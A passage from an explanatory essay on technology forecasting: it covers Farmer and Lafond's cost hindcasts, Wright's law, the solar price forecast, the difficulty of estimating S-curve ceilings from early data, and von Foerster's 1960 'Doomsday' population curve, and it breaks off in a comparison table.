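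Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have higher volatility (K). Their fitted line is K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (rate of improvement), which accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. They didn't expect this relationship and only guess at its cause, for example that investing in technology involves a trade-off between risk and return. On this line, a technology improving at 5% a year has a volatility of about 0.06, and one improving at 0.50 a year on the logarithmic scale has a volatility of 0.40. With five yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, the standard error is a factor of 1.4 for the slow technology and about 9 for the fast one. These errors equal about six years of progress for the slow technology but only about four for the fast one.

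Transistors are an exception, with a volatility of 0.24 compared with the 0.40 given by the line. Memory chips, which improved almost as quickly, had a volatility of 0.38, and DNA sequencing, with a drift of −0.84, had a volatility of 0.83. Moore's law is therefore an unusually steady example to use as a model for fast-improving technologies.

### Six thousand forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting past years using only earlier data. They collected 66 cost series, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. In every possible year of every series, they estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast each later year, up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391 forecasts. They used only five changes because a short window leaves more years to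 test on.

The 6,391 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests, because many of them overlap. A forecast made in 1970 for 1985, for example, covers most of the same years as one made in 1971 for 1985. Long series also supply a disproportionate share of the forecasts. The series for American milk runs for 79 years and supplies 1,270 of them, a fifth of the total, although the cost of milk fell by only 2% a year. Farmer and Lafond found that the pattern changed little when they gave each technology equal weight or removed half the technologies at random. To account for the overlap, they simulated many datasets with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, ran the same forecasting procedure on each, and compared the real errors with the simulated ones.

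The errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula says. But they were too large, with squared errors about twice the predicted size at every distance. Farmer and Lafond dealt with this by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year:

y(t) − y(t−1) = µ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

With a positive θ (theta), a year of unusually slow progress tends to be followed by another. Averaging prices over a year can create this pattern where none exists, which may explain some of it. When θ is 0.63, the predicted errors match the real ones at nearly all horizons from 1 to 20 years. Over long horizons, this θ multiplies the variance by about 1.9. In the transistor example, it widens the standard error from a factor of 3.7 to about 5.5.

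There is some reason to doubt that correction. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ directly from the cost series, the average was only about 0.25, and the model still fitted the forecast errors poorly with that value. They chose 0.63 because it makes the model fit the errors, so it may reflect something else, such as drifts that change over time. They say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified. In the correction's favor, they adjusted only one number to match the errors at 20 horizons, with no guarantee that any value would work.

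Forecasts improved as the window grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, roughly as they should if the drift is stable, so for costs it was better to use the longer record than only the most recent years. At long horizons, costs fell somewhat more slowly than predicted. Chance could explain the difference up to 11 years ahead but probably not beyond that, though fewer series are long enough to test the longer horizons.

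### The thirteen series that dropped out

The 13 series that Farmer and Lafond removed include crude oil, petrol, corn, refined sugar and natural-gas power plants. They also include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year over the 20 years of data. Six of the ten energy technologies in the original set failed the test for improvement.

Farmer and Lafond tested each series for improvement over its full length and left out those that failed. That is reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but nobody could have run the test at the time of the forecast. If a cost fell for six years and then rose for fifteen, a forecaster with only the first six years of data would have predicted further falls and been badly wrong, and the full-length test would probably have removed the series. The measured errors therefore describe technologies that we already know kept improving for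 long enough to pass. For a trend that someone has noticed today, the errors are probably larger, and the study can't show by how much.

Farmer and Lafond would answer that their 53 series contain breaks in trend and that the hindcast errors include the effects. They conclude that breaks are not "so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast". That conclusion is fair for the series they kept, but they would have excluded any series in which a break wiped out the improvement.

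The collection was also selective from the start, because series were included mainly when data were available, and researchers tend to publish cost curves for products whose costs fell. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 series, and many of those come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they end before the 1973 oil shock.

Famous trends are an especially biased sample. People know about Moore's law because it lasted, and forecasters want to predict whether the next trend will last. Farmer and Lafond's opening example shows the problem. Nuclear power and solar cells both entered practical use in the late 1950s. By 2013 the price of solar modules had fallen about 2,330-fold, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive. The price of coal had gone up and down for 150 years without any trend. A forecaster who starts from the solar curve will think that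 new energy technologies get cheap. It is better to start from every technology that looked promising at the same age, but nobody has charted most of them.

### Forecasting from output instead of time

Farmer and Lafond's method uses only the calendar. Wright's law uses experience. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. If x is the logarithm of cumulative production, the law is:

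y = y₀ + ωx

The exponent ω (omega) is negative. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated it at −0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 23%.

Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law when Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of hindcast on 51 technologies, although it seems a better basis for a forecast because it proposes a cause. They gave Wright's law an advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew future production exactly, which no real forecaster does. The gap was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare.

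The two laws nearly tie because cumulative production grows almost steadily for most products. Annual production jumps around, but a running total smooths out the jumps. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, then x rises by r every year and y changes by ωr, which is Moore's law with a drift of ωr. For solar modules, ω was −0.380 and r was 0.318 a year, giving a drift of −0.121, which matches the drift fitted directly. One could tell the laws apart only where production fluctuated a lot.

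Whether costs fall because of production or simply with time hardly matters for a passive forecast, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to subsidise a technology. If production causes costs to fall, buying more solar panels makes the next ones cheaper, but if costs fall with time anyway, it's better to wait. The data can't easily settle this, because low prices may also increase sales. Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, a review of a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking, lists one attempt to get around the problem. Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer studied American military production in the Second World War, when generals rather than prices determined how much factories made. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to the passage of time.

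### The solar forecast, eleven years on

Farmer and Lafond used their method to publish a forecast of solar module prices, which can be checked against data they hadn't seen. The price in 2013 was 82 cents per watt of capacity. From all 33 yearly changes in their data, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Their formula gives a central forecast for 2024 of 27 cents in 2013 dollars, with a standard error of a factor of 2.2, or a range of 13 to 59 cents.

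In late 2024, Chinese manufacturers were exporting modules for about 10 cents a watt, or roughly 8 cents in 2013 dollars. That is less than a third of the central forecast for that year and near the bottom of the 95% range. It is already below the central forecast for 2030 (15 cents). The price had fallen by about 20% a year, twice as fast as the trend. The 8-cent figure is not entirely representative, because Chinese factories had overbuilt and many were selling at a loss, and tariffs meant that American buyers paid more than twice as much. But few choices of price would make the forecast too optimistic.

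Wright's law would have done no better, even with perfect knowledge of how many panels people would install. Global solar capacity grew roughly 15-fold between 2013 and 2024, a little under four doublings. A 23% fall in price per doubling would have brought the price down to about 29 cents.

Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the amount of solar energy, and this time the error was in the other direction. Solar output had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades, and if that continued, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027. They called this "only an extrapolation", gave no error margin, and warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of all energy, so it will not reach 20% by 2027. Expert projections were too low, however. The International Energy Agency's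 scenario for rapid growth in renewables had solar reaching 16% of electricity only in 2050.

The same group has since turned to forecasting how far technologies spread. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) replace the exponential with an S-curve and estimate that solar will supply about 85 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, roughly as much as all the useful energy people consume today. Their 90% interval runs from 18 to 290. They conclude that even the most aggressive official scenarios are too pessimistic about solar, though their central estimate supports this more clearly than their wide interval does. The width is to their credit, because an S-curve's ceiling is very hard to estimate from early data, as the next section discusses.

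### Scoring old forecasts

Hindcasts show how well a rule would have predicted past data, but to find out how well people forecast when their reputations were at stake, researchers have scored old predictions. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright assessed the list in 2002. Reviewers judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications met that standard.

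This gives some support to trend forecasting, because computing had the steadiest trend of any field on the list. But Kahn and Wiener mostly predicted that something would exist, not how much of it there would be, and they wrote two years after Moore's article. Predictions about a field that happened to grow quickly will score well even if the forecasters reasoned badly.

In 2013 Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and two colleagues compared forecasts by method. Of the nine attributes they examined, only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods, which include trend extrapolation, beat qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts beat long-range ones. However, forecasts from experts were the most likely to come true at some point. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting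 when. Predicted events were as likely to arrive early as late.

The difference between "whether" and "when" could partly be a selection effect. People fit a curve to a technology that already exists and has a record, so whether it will happen is mostly settled, while experts are asked the questions for which there is no data.

In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing both methods on the same question. They compared experts' earlier forecasts of what energy technologies would cost in 2019 with what statistical models of the Moore and Wright kind would have predicted. The models did better overall, but both approaches underestimated progress for almost every technology, as Farmer and Lafond's forecast did for solar prices. Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were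 too low by about a factor of three.

In a 2019 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser was sceptical about learning much from scorecards of past forecasts. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, and it's often unclear how seriously the forecasters meant them. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so readers can't tell a confident error from a guess, and the studies rarely compare the forecasts with a simple baseline. Vague wording can change a score greatly. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, while a critic who scored the same public list of predictions arrived at 7%.

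Even the formal literature contains few tests. Tsai and colleagues found 5,498 articles, of which only 25 met their criteria. Farmer and Lafond's hindcast is unusually strong evidence because it applies one rule to every series and can be scored without judgement. But it scores only costs. A forecast that solar modules will reach 27 cents is easy to check, but a forecast that solar power will replace coal also depends on storage, grids and politics. None of the 6,391 forecasts tested the step from lower costs to that kind of change.

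## Why early data cannot show where an S-curve will level off

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts assume that a trend continues at the same average rate. Costs can follow such a trend for a long time, but the adoption of a technology can't follow one indefinitely, because it eventually runs out of buyers. Forecasters usually deal with this by fitting an S-curve, which has a built-in limit. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, traces the logistic version to Pierre-François Verhulst, who developed it in 1838 to describe population growth. An S-curve forecast looks more cautious than an exponential one, but the forecaster needs a value for the limit, and early data contain almost no information about it. Limits fitted to early data usually turn out too low.

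### The brake in the equation

It helps to write the logistic equation from the first section with its brake as a separate factor, H:

dy/dt = k × H(y) × y, with H(y) = 1 − y/L

Here y is the quantity, and k and L are the initial growth rate and the ceiling, as before. Sandberg and colleagues call H the damping term, and it is the only part of the equation that contains L. When y is 1% of L, H is 0.99, so the quantity grows at 99% of its initial rate. To estimate L at that stage, a forecaster has to measure a slowdown of one part in a hundred.

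Suppose two quantities start at 1 with k = 0.5 a year, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.71 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 12 | 80 | 288 | 403 |
| 20 | 100 | 957 | 22,026 |

After four years, both quantities have grown about sevenfold and differ by less than 6%. After 20 years, one is nearly ten times the other.

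In practice, forecasters also have to estimate the growth rate, k, which makes their task harder. A curve with a ceiling of 100 and k = 0.515 stays within 1.5% of the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and k = 0.5 throughout the first four years. If each reading is typically off by 2%, a handful of readings can't separate the two, so a 3% error in the growth rate can hide a tenfold error in the ceiling.

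The ceiling has a smaller effect on timing. The first quantity reaches its inflection point after 9.2 years and the second after 13.8. Multiplying the ceiling by ten delays the inflection point by about ln 10 / k, which is 4.6 years here, and doubling the ceiling delays it by about one doubling time. A forecaster who has the growth rate right can therefore be wrong about the final level by a factor of ten and still predict the inflection point to within a few years.

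### Curves that share their first half

If the data were perfect and the curve were certainly logistic, three readings would be enough to calculate the ceiling exactly. But Sandberg and colleagues argue that there is usually no reason to think the process is exactly logistic. In a logistic curve, the relative growth rate falls linearly as y rises, and real growth might slow in some other way.

They give the example of a brake that stays off until the quantity reaches half its ceiling:

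H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Below L/2, this H equals 1, so growth is exponential. Above L/2, it falls linearly to zero at the ceiling. With k = 0.5 and a starting value of 1, curves of this type with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 are identical for the first 7.8 years, during which both grow 50-fold. Even with infinitely many error-free readings from those years, no one could tell them apart. Passing the inflection point does not always reveal the ceiling either, since Sandberg and colleagues also drew curves that match up to that point and then level off at different heights.

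A brake that comes on at exactly half the ceiling is artificial, but adoption may work similarly. Marketing theory divides a new product's buyers into groups, from "innovators" through the majority to "laggards". Early sales come entirely from the first groups. If the majority buys for different reasons, those sales contain no information about how many people will eventually buy. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic with the same structure, in which a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation time. Under two very different settings of the simulation, the case counts were the same for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

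A forecaster can avoid the problem by assuming a logistic curve, which always yields some ceiling, but the precision of that estimate then comes from the assumption. In 1998 Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known curves and found that how well a curve fit the data was a poor guide to whether it had produced them.

### Why the turn always seems near

Random error makes this worse. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the cases so far. The real inflection point came at about time 20. Until then, each fit placed the inflection point close to the date of the forecast, so a forecaster who refitted the curve each day would have kept predicting that it was near.

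A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so a forecast that the curve is steepest now implies a ceiling of about twice the current value. Early estimates do tend towards that figure, but a forecaster with almost no information would reach it too. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the ceiling is above the current value y, and considers every order of magnitude equally plausible. The standard way to express this puts the probability that the ceiling is above any larger value x at y/x, so there is an even chance that it is above 2y. A fit that gives a ceiling of 2y may therefore contain no information from the data.

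Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound. This holds if the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the increase in the quantity, or if the fall comes later than that. If the rate falls sharply at the start, the estimate is more like an upper bound.

### Oil, population and infections

Forecasts of "peak oil" drifted in the same way over several decades. In 1956 the geophysicist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. His approach treats the total amount of oil extracted to date as an S-curve. Annual production is the slope of that curve, which is bell-shaped and peaks when half of the eventual total has been extracted. Anyone who predicts the date of the peak is therefore also estimating the ceiling.

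Production in individual oil regions often follows this pattern. For the world as a whole, forecasters since Hubbert have repeatedly announced an imminent peak, but production was still rising when Sandberg and colleagues wrote in 2021. These forecasters had plenty of data and correctly assumed that the amount of oil is finite.

Not all of them fitted S-curves, so the fitting method can't be the only cause. Another cause is that the ceiling can move. The amount of oil worth extracting depends on its price and on drilling methods, and both change while the forecaster is collecting data. If those changes raise the ceiling, even a perfect estimate of today's ceiling will be too low.

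In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the population of the United States, which later grew past the ceiling their curve predicted.

In July 2020, Peipei Wang and colleagues combined a logistic model with machine learning and predicted that the COVID-19 pandemic would peak in late October, with 14.12 million infections worldwide in total. By September 2021 the number of cases was at least ten times as high. Sandberg and colleagues partly blame such failures on governments and on later waves that the models left out. This partly excuses the fitting procedure, because no fit to the first wave could have included the second, but a health ministry that relied on the forecast would still have been unprepared.

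### How low the fitted ceilings are

With real data, it's hard to say how much of a forecast's error came from the method and how much from events. To isolate the method's error, Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 adoption histories with a known ceiling. Each had 50 yearly observations, an initial growth rate of 0.3 and random errors of about 10% in the early years. He fitted logistic curves to the data up to various stages of adoption.

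When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was 40% of the true one, with half of the estimates between 20% and 55%. The median estimate put the inflection point 7 years away, when it was really 10 years away. The forecasts followed the true curve until about 20% adoption and then fell below it. The bias persisted until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve. The estimated growth rate was about right at every stage.

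A ceiling of 40% is eight times the 5% adoption level, so these fits placed the ceiling further above current adoption than the rule of 2y suggests. Wagenvoort's simulations were probably an easier case, because the errors were small and he fitted the same kind of curve that had generated the data.

Many forecasters instead use non-linear least squares, which fits the curve directly to the raw values. It gives a miss of ten units the same weight whether the value is 20 or 2,000, although errors usually grow with the value. At 5% adoption, its median estimate was better, at 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 20% of the true ceiling to 20 times the true ceiling. A few enormous estimates made the average forecast far too high, while the typical forecast was too low.

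Wagenvoort offers this as a statistical explanation of Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The simulations explain the long-run half well but support the short-run half less clearly, because overestimating the early effect would require too high a growth rate, and the fitted growth rates showed almost no bias.

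### Correcting the bias

Because the growth rate and the size of the random errors can be estimated early, Wagenvoort uses them to correct the ceiling. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a logistic curve to the real data and record the growth rate, the size of the errors, the ceiling and the date of the inflection point.
2. Simulate many S-curves with that growth rate and error size and an arbitrary known ceiling. Fit each one at several stages of adoption, and record how far short the fitted ceiling falls at each stage.
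3. Find the stage at which the simulated fits place the inflection point as far ahead as the real fit does. This is the estimate of how far adoption has come.
4. Divide the fitted ceiling by the shortfall at that stage, and refit the other parameters.

In simulations with 5% of the curve observed, the median corrected ceiling was about right, and half of the estimates fell between 60% and 125% of the true value. With errors twice as large, the correction worked much less well, and the median corrected ceiling at 1 to 5% adoption was only 30 to 80% of the true one.

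Wagenvoort estimated the errors in the real data on solar capacity at about 0.52 on the same scale, five times the level at which the method performed well. The corrected curve puts solar capacity at about 9,000 gigawatts in 2030, up from 1,852 in 2024. That is growth of about 30% a year, roughly as fast as solar has been growing, so the corrected S-curve gives almost the same forecast as an exponential. His forecast that electric vehicles will make up about 70% of new car sales in 2030 rests on only 15 yearly observations. He presents both forecasts as illustrations of the method, not as definitive predictions.

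The correction also depends on the process being logistic and the ceiling staying fixed. It removes a bias in fitting, but it wouldn't have helped with a second wave of infections or a new way of drilling for oil.

### Do technologies grow exponentially at first?

The argument so far assumes that growth is nearly exponential at the start. If growth slowed noticeably from the first year, early data would contain information about the ceiling. This happens with the popular Gompertz curve, which Benjamin Gompertz introduced in 1825 in a study of human mortality. Its growth rate is k × ln(L/y), which falls by the same amount each time y doubles. A forecaster who knew that a technology followed a Gompertz curve could estimate its ceiling much earlier.

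Wagenvoort and his co-authors collected 1,362 time series to find out which curve technologies follow. They kept 120, from medieval monasteries and canals to mobile phones, and included only series that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling, so that the outcome was known.

The first test used the years up to 10% adoption for these 120 series and 11 energy series. In 89% of the 131, the yearly growth rate showed no statistically significant trend over time, as expected under exponential growth. The growth rate fell in 14 of the other 15, often because growth was very fast below 0.5% adoption and then settled down. The evidence for exponential growth is weaker than the 89% suggests, because some series had only five or six early observations and the test used a strict 1% significance threshold, so it would have missed many modest slowdowns. The test does rule out a Gompertz-like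 slowdown large enough to detect in most of the series.

The second test compared whole curves. The logistic curve is symmetrical, so growth slows after the inflection point just as it sped up before it. The 120 histories were on average slightly lopsided. The curve chosen to represent them has a growth rate of k × (1 − (y/L)^β) with β = 2/3 (β = 1 gives the logistic). Its inflection point is at 46.5% of the ceiling L, not 50%, and it takes longer to level off than it took to rise. A symmetrical curve fitted to the first half of such a history will therefore misjudge the second half.

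With each history rescaled to the same start, speed and ceiling, this single curve accounted for 93% of the variation. The logistic and Gompertz curves fitted nearly as well (91% for the Gompertz). Even 120 nearly complete histories barely distinguish the three curves by how well they fit, yet the curves give very different forecasts from early data.

### Forecasting from 5% adoption

Forecasting tests distinguish them better. Each hindcast started from the point where the technology had reached 5% of its ceiling. The forecasts were probability distributions that started from the range of growth rates and errors across the whole collection. Only 68 of the 120 series had enough early data to be included. The table shows the factor by which the median forecast was too high or too low for the typical technology. The factors are converted from the logarithmic errors in the thesis, assuming natural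 logarithms.

| Level being forecast | β = 2/3 | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of ceiling | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

Forecasts made at 5% adoption typically missed by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Wagenvoort describes the errors as typically within a factor of two, but they are close to 1 on the logarithmic scale, and an error of 1 in natural logarithms is a factor of 2.7. Errors of this size are still respectable, since a forecast of no further growth would be too low by a factor of 20 at the ceiling, but the errors were larger for half of the technologies.

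Actual adoption exceeded the upper part of the forecast's probability ranges too often, so the researchers widened the ranges, mostly upwards, until they matched the historical results. When they tested the same procedure on artificial data that followed the model's curve exactly, the ranges needed almost no widening. Real technologies therefore depart from the curve in ways the model doesn't capture, usually by growing more than it predicts.

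These tests have the same weakness as Farmer and Lafond's cost series, because every technology in the collection completed its S-curve. Forecasts for a technology that stalled early and disappeared would have been too high. β and the starting ranges were also chosen using the full histories, so the forecasts benefited slightly from later data.

S-curves did less well in a study of forecasts of the number of research papers in different technical fields. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) compared them with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates a series from its own recent values and changes and needs no ceiling. The two were about equally accurate for most technologies, but for a minority of emerging technologies the S-curves' error was about a hundred times larger. Glavackij and colleagues concluded that the simple method, ARIMA, is preferable.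 Counts of papers may not behave like sales or installed capacity, but the S-curves failed on technologies with little history, as Wagenvoort's simulations would suggest.

### Where else a ceiling can come from

Some ceilings can be known without fitting a curve. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and no more than 100% of households can own a refrigerator. One pair of researchers proposed that logistic forecasts become reliable once the quantity passes a third of its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues note that the same researchers had badly underestimated their ceilings. The rule is useful only if the ceiling is estimated from something other than the fitted curve.

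Outside knowledge of the growth rate helps as well. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling from five noisy readings, the last taken at 27% of the ceiling. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. The experiment probably makes the estimates look better than they are, because it allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centered on the correct answer. The physicist Theodore Modis suggests fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling.

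For many quantities, outside knowledge gives only a very distant limit. The sunlight that reaches the Earth limits solar power, but that limit is too high to help anyone plan for 2050. Even a market limit can move. World energy use, for example, has grown by about 2% a year since 1960.

In such cases, a forecaster can honestly give only a wide range. Wagenvoort estimates that solar power has reached between 0.3% and 14% of its ceiling, with a median of 2.2%. At 14%, growth would start to slow almost at once. For wind, whose growth already seems to be slowing, the range is 12% to 63%. In the thesis, Wagenvoort forecasts solar output in 2050 of between 13 and 470 petawatt-hours a year, an even wider range than the one in the paper by Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues.

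### "Every exponential ends"

People often answer an exponential forecast by saying that every exponential ends. This is true of anything with a physical limit, but it gives no date, and a forecast needs one. Sceptics who supply a date by fitting an S-curve are making a forecast of their own, usually with a turn close to the present. (Forecasters have fitted S-curves to AI results too, as a later section discusses.)

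Predicting the turn too early can produce a larger error than extending the exponential for too long. The quantity with a ceiling of 1,000 in the first table stands at 52 in year 8. One forecaster extends the exponential from there, while another concludes that the turn has come and predicts a ceiling of twice the current value, or 104. By year 12 the first forecast is too high by a factor of 1.3, and the second is too low by a factor of at least 2.8. The exponential remains the better forecast until about year 18, when the quantity has reached 89% of its ceiling. Its error then grows quickly, and by year 20 it is too high by a factor of 22.

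If the quantity had been halfway to its ceiling in year 8, the second forecaster would have been right, and the first forecaster's forecast would have been about four times too high by year 12. Which forecast is better depends on how much of the curve is already complete, and for solar power that could be anywhere from 1/300 to 1/7.

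## The population curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

In the logistic equation, growth slows as a population rises. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three researchers at the University of Illinois, instead used an equation in which growth speeds up as numbers rise, and fitted it to two thousand years of human population estimates. The fitted curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The real population stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s, then fell increasingly far behind it.

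### Growth that speeds up with numbers

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. They conceded that the logistic curve suits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes, which compete with each other, so that crowding hurts them. But people can communicate and form coalitions. The authors suggested that a large enough coalition is like a single player in a game against nature, and that extra members make it a stronger player, better able to remove hazards and raise living standards. For support they pointed to the growth of cities and of mass communication. (The economist Michael Kremer later gave a similar idea a more careful form, which the section on economic history covers.)

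To turn this into an equation, they let the growth rate g, meaning births minus deaths per person per year, depend on the size of the population:

g = g₀ · N^(1/α), so that dN/dt = g₀ · N^(1 + 1/α)

Here g₀ and α (alpha) are constants to estimate from data. The equation is easiest to solve by following the quantity N^(−1/α), which falls by the same amount, g₀/α, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date, and when N^(−1/α) is zero, N is infinite. Calling that date tₛ gives:

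N(t) = C / (tₛ − t)^α, with C = (α/g₀)^α

If α is exactly 1, this is the hyperbola from the first section. The growth rate at time t is α/(tₛ − t), so for a given α it depends only on the time left until tₛ.

The doubling time also depends only on the time left. It is (1 − 2^(−1/α)) × (tₛ − t), which for α = 0.99 is 0.503 of the time remaining. The paper gives 0.445, which doesn't follow from its own formula. With 66 years left in late 1960, the population should double by early 1994, again by mid-2010, and again by late 2018.

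### Twenty-four estimates and a date

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Several came from encyclopaedias and almanacs, and the authors threw out any that seemed to copy another. A least-squares fit gave:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically deviated from this curve by about 7%. The paper gave an error of 5.5 years either way for the date and 0.009 for the exponent. It had described the link between population size and growth rate as weak, but an exponent this close to 1 makes the link strong, since doubling the population roughly doubles its growth rate.

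They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They added that in 1960 the extrapolation ran only 69 years past the last observation, in 1958, or about 4% of 1,958 years.

This makes the forecast look much safer than it was. A hyperbola's growth rate depends on the time left before it reaches infinity. Over the period the data covered, that time fell from about 2,027 years to 69, which is fewer than five halvings, and infinitely many remained after 1958. The margin of 5.5 years is narrow for a similar reason. A 7% error in the population shifts the date by about 7% of the time left, and 7% of 69 years is just under five years. The margin therefore shrinks as the date approaches, whether or not the population will keep growing in the same way.

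Newer data also weaken the claim about the monarchs. Using estimates that reach back to 10,000 BCE, Yakovenko found that a curve fitted to the years before 1700 has its singularity in 3130. With that curve, Elizabeth I would have missed the 2026 date by about 1,100 years. It puts the population in the year 1 at about 190 million, twice the 95 million that the 1960 formula gives, and the two curves agree at around 0.57 billion in the 1690s. The 1960 formula's close fit over two millennia therefore depended partly on the old estimates used, and with better ones the single hyperbola holds only from about 1700.

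Running the formula backwards shows its limits too. It gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago and of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper notes that the assumption of communication must lose some of its meaning so far back, but doesn't consider whether it might also lose its meaning in the future.

### How seriously they meant it

13 November was von Foerster's birthday and, in 2026, a Friday. The fitted date of 2026.87, rounded to two decimals, covers about four days in mid-November, so his birthday was one of the few dates he could choose. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, too wide to establish even the year.

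TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe people would multiply to infinity in 66 years. He was using the equation to argue that a population growing at an accelerating rate is headed for trouble. He had trained as a magician, and SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) describes the article as a blend of science and stagecraft. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers, reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster and his coauthors first planned to have humanity "choke" to death. They changed "choke" to "be squeezed", and the article became famous for predicting that its readers' great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve.

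The policy advice was serious. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought that technology would keep feeding people, as it had for a hundred generations, so people would have to limit the population deliberately because famine wouldn't. They called the control mechanism a "peoplo-stat". Population stays constant when births equal deaths, and since nobody wants shorter lives, births would have to fall. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly over two children per family, and they warned that this would get harder every year. They listed legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children and the loss of tax deductions as measures, and added space travel as a joke.

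MacEachern finds the proposal for a "peoplo-stat" vague on its most important point, how population would be controlled. Some people worried about population in 1960 wanted better access to birth control, while others wanted licences for childbirth or an end to foreign aid, and the term could cover any of these measures.

### The replies in *Science*

*Science* printed letters about the article in March 1961, under the heading "Doomsday". Mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Von Foerster and his students defended both the mathematics and the conclusion in a reply printed with the letters. According to MacEachern, von Foerster wrote a withering rebuttal to one letter, learned at the last moment that its writer had been joking, and had to revise the rebuttal before it went to print.

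Ansley Coale, a demographer at Princeton, joined the debate that June with a letter titled "Population Density and Growth". The title refers to the paper's central assumption, that a denser population grows faster. The authors' reply was about three times as long as his letter. In April 1962 they published another reply, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Ahlburg and Lutz later rejected the distinction in its title.

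The 1960 article contains both a projection and a forecast. Its subtitle is a projection that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two millennia, so the impossibility of an infinite population doesn't refute it. But the article also states that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and only a forecast needs a margin like that. The "if" is therefore not a fair defence of that prediction.

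Many readers took the article as a forecast. Textbooks in genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation through the 1980s, usually at face value. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in support of chemical pest control, although the authors had argued that food would not run out.

### Why the curve looked right for thirty years

Two later notes in *Science* checked the forecast. The mathematician James Serrin published "Is 'Doomsday' on Target?" in July 1975. The formula gives 3.6 billion people for that year, but the world had about 4.1 billion. Stuart Umpleby, a former student of von Foerster's, published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in September 1987. The formula gives 4.7 billion for that year, when the world's population passed five billion.

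The table compares the formula with the United Nations' 2024 estimates. The growth rates are averages since the previous row.

| Year | Curve (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Growth of the curve, % a year | Actual growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 | | |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
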